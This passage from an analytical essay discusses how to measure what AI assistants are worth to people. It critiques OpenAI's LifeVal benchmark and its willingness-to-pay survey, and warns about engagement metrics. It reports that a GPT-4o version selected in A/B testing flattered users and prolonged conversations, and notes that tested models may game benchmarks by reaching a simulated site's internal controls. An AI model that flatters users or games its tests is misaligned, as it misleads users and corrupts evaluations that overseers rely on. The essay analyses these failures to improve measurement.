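Developers can also use these measures much earlier, when they choose which tasks to test their models on. OpenAI did this for *LifeVal*, published in November 2026. Its researchers took activities from the American Time Use Survey and the Multinational Time Use Study, merged similar ones and removed paid work.

The researchers considered weighting each activity by the time people spend on it, but decided that time was often a poor guide to value. Choosing health insurance might take an evening a year, but a bad choice can cost thousands of dollars. They could have valued paid work by multiplying hours by wages, but this wouldn't work for unpaid tasks like people choosing their own insurance.

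They instead measured willingness to pay, asking 3,837 Americans to imagine a perfect digital assistant that knew their preferences, made no mistakes and could do anything except physical work. Each person gave the most they would have paid over 2025 for its help with each of up to 30 activities. The researchers excluded the more than half who failed at least one of five checks on understanding and attention, which left 1,826 people. They capped the answers for each activity at the 95th percentile, averaged them and scaled the averages up to the whole country. The total was more than $1.7 trillion a year across 148 categories.

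| Area of life | Estimated willingness to pay per year |
|---|---|
| Household activities and services | $505 billion |
| Caring for and helping others | $329 billion |
| Education | $190 billion |
| Government services and civic obligations | $46 billion |
| Eating and drinking | $3 billion |

The researchers then divided a target of 800 test tasks among the activities in proportion to these values. The published test has 169 tasks, each written by someone who had done that task several times in their own life.

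The $1.7 trillion is much too high as an estimate of what people would spend. It comes to about $6,360 per person a year, or $530 a month, more than four times the $124.50 a month that the average user in the Stanford survey wanted for giving up all AI tools. The survey figure should be the higher of the two, because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

One reason the total reaches $6,360 is that each person valued a random selection of activities, one at a time, without having to fit the sums into a household budget. An average of $43 a year for each of 148 activities adds up to that total. The categories also overlap. Someone might offer $40 for help with using home repair services and another $40 for help with phone calls to them, when one assistant would handle both as a single job.

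The survey also asked people to imagine a perfect assistant, but in one analysis of the test, the model met only a third of the scoring criteria that depended on information in the user's past conversations. LifeVal lists survey framing and people's ability to imagine such an assistant among its limitations. The researchers found that household spending, wages and the feelings people report during each activity explained only about 40 per cent of the variation in the survey values.

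An error that inflated the value of every category equally wouldn't affect the choice of tasks, which depends only on relative values. Differences in income are a more serious problem. LifeVal cites evidence that paperwork stops eligible families from claiming benefits, but those families can pay little for help, so a method based on willingness to pay gives their needs a small share of the tasks. OpenAI could correct for this by applying income weights like HM Treasury's before dividing up the tasks.

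LifeVal would help in the first stage of a release because it measures whether a model completes a task. It doesn't measure whether people's lives improve when a model does the task for them.

### When a measure becomes a target

OpenAI said in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. When it announced advertising in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it repeated that it does not optimise for time spent and said it puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

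These commitments leave room for other ways of rewarding use. The 2025 statement also said that OpenAI watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Like a count of messages, that figure doesn't show whether people return because ChatGPT helps them or out of habit. The blogger Reece (2026) objected that once a company makes money from ads, it is hard not to optimise for more of them. By the end of August 2026, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Advertisers pay to reach people who are using the product, so a company may earn less if its assistant settles Carol's paperwork in one message instead of ten.

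An episode from April 2025 shows how a measure of satisfaction can go wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times. In an A/B test, OpenAI had given different versions of GPT-4o to different users and compared the results. Users preferred one version's answers and were more likely to come back to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that this version was too eager to flatter people and prolong conversations. OpenAI released it anyway on a Friday and, after users complained, had decided by Sunday to withdraw it. The company found that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

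Both measures in that test improved when the chatbot flattered people, so neither could have revealed the problem. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that repeated tests of this kind will select models that keep users coming back, even if nobody intends it. Pressure to grow makes this more likely, because a company with a target for daily users has a reason to doubt any safety change that makes people return less often. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that OpenAI's new, safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year, a target that Platformer also reported.

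Companies can game welfare measures too. A developer rewarded for its users' mood right after a chat could make its chatbot flatter them. One rewarded for minutes saved could ask users how long a task would have taken without AI and encourage high guesses. A developer could raise the price people ask for giving up its assistant by storing records like Carol's in a form they can't take elsewhere. The model being tested may also find a shortcut, so LifeVal scores a run zero if the model reaches the internal controls of the simulated websites.

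The best protection against inflated results is to pair measures that are hard to inflate together. Flattery might improve people's mood after a chat, but it shouldn't cut the paperwork time they record in a diary. Locking in Carol's records would raise her price without saving her any more time. It also helps if the people who collect the results don't work for the team whose bonuses depend on those results, and if the company commits in advance to publishing them.

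### Data and speed

Developers hold most of the data outside researchers need. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) draws on OpenAI Signals, a set of published figures on how often people use ChatGPT and for what. Because these figures are totals and averages, researchers cannot link them to individual users' diaries, pay or loneliness. Researchers can ask users to share their own records, but about a quarter of the people in Zhao and colleagues' follow-up survey did not. A government could require large developers to keep comparison groups and let approved researchers use the results and, with users' consent, link them to surveys.

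Models also change while a study is under way. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* counted five announced updates that affected one person's use of ChatGPT in October 2025. Zhao and colleagues finished their main fieldwork in July 2026 and published in November. LifeVal tested five OpenAI models that came out in less than a year.

A company running the paperwork trial could keep the assistant on one version for twelve weeks. This would give a clear estimate of that version's effect, but the company may already have replaced it by the time the results are in. It could instead let the assistant update as usual and measure the effect of having the current version. This is usually closer to the decision the company faces, since users will get the updates too, but it should record which model people were using each week. If it opened a new waiting list every three months, it could see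 whether the time saved was growing or shrinking. With a single group of 1,600, it could estimate time saved only to within about 7 minutes either way, so it would need to combine several groups before concluding that an update had made a small difference.
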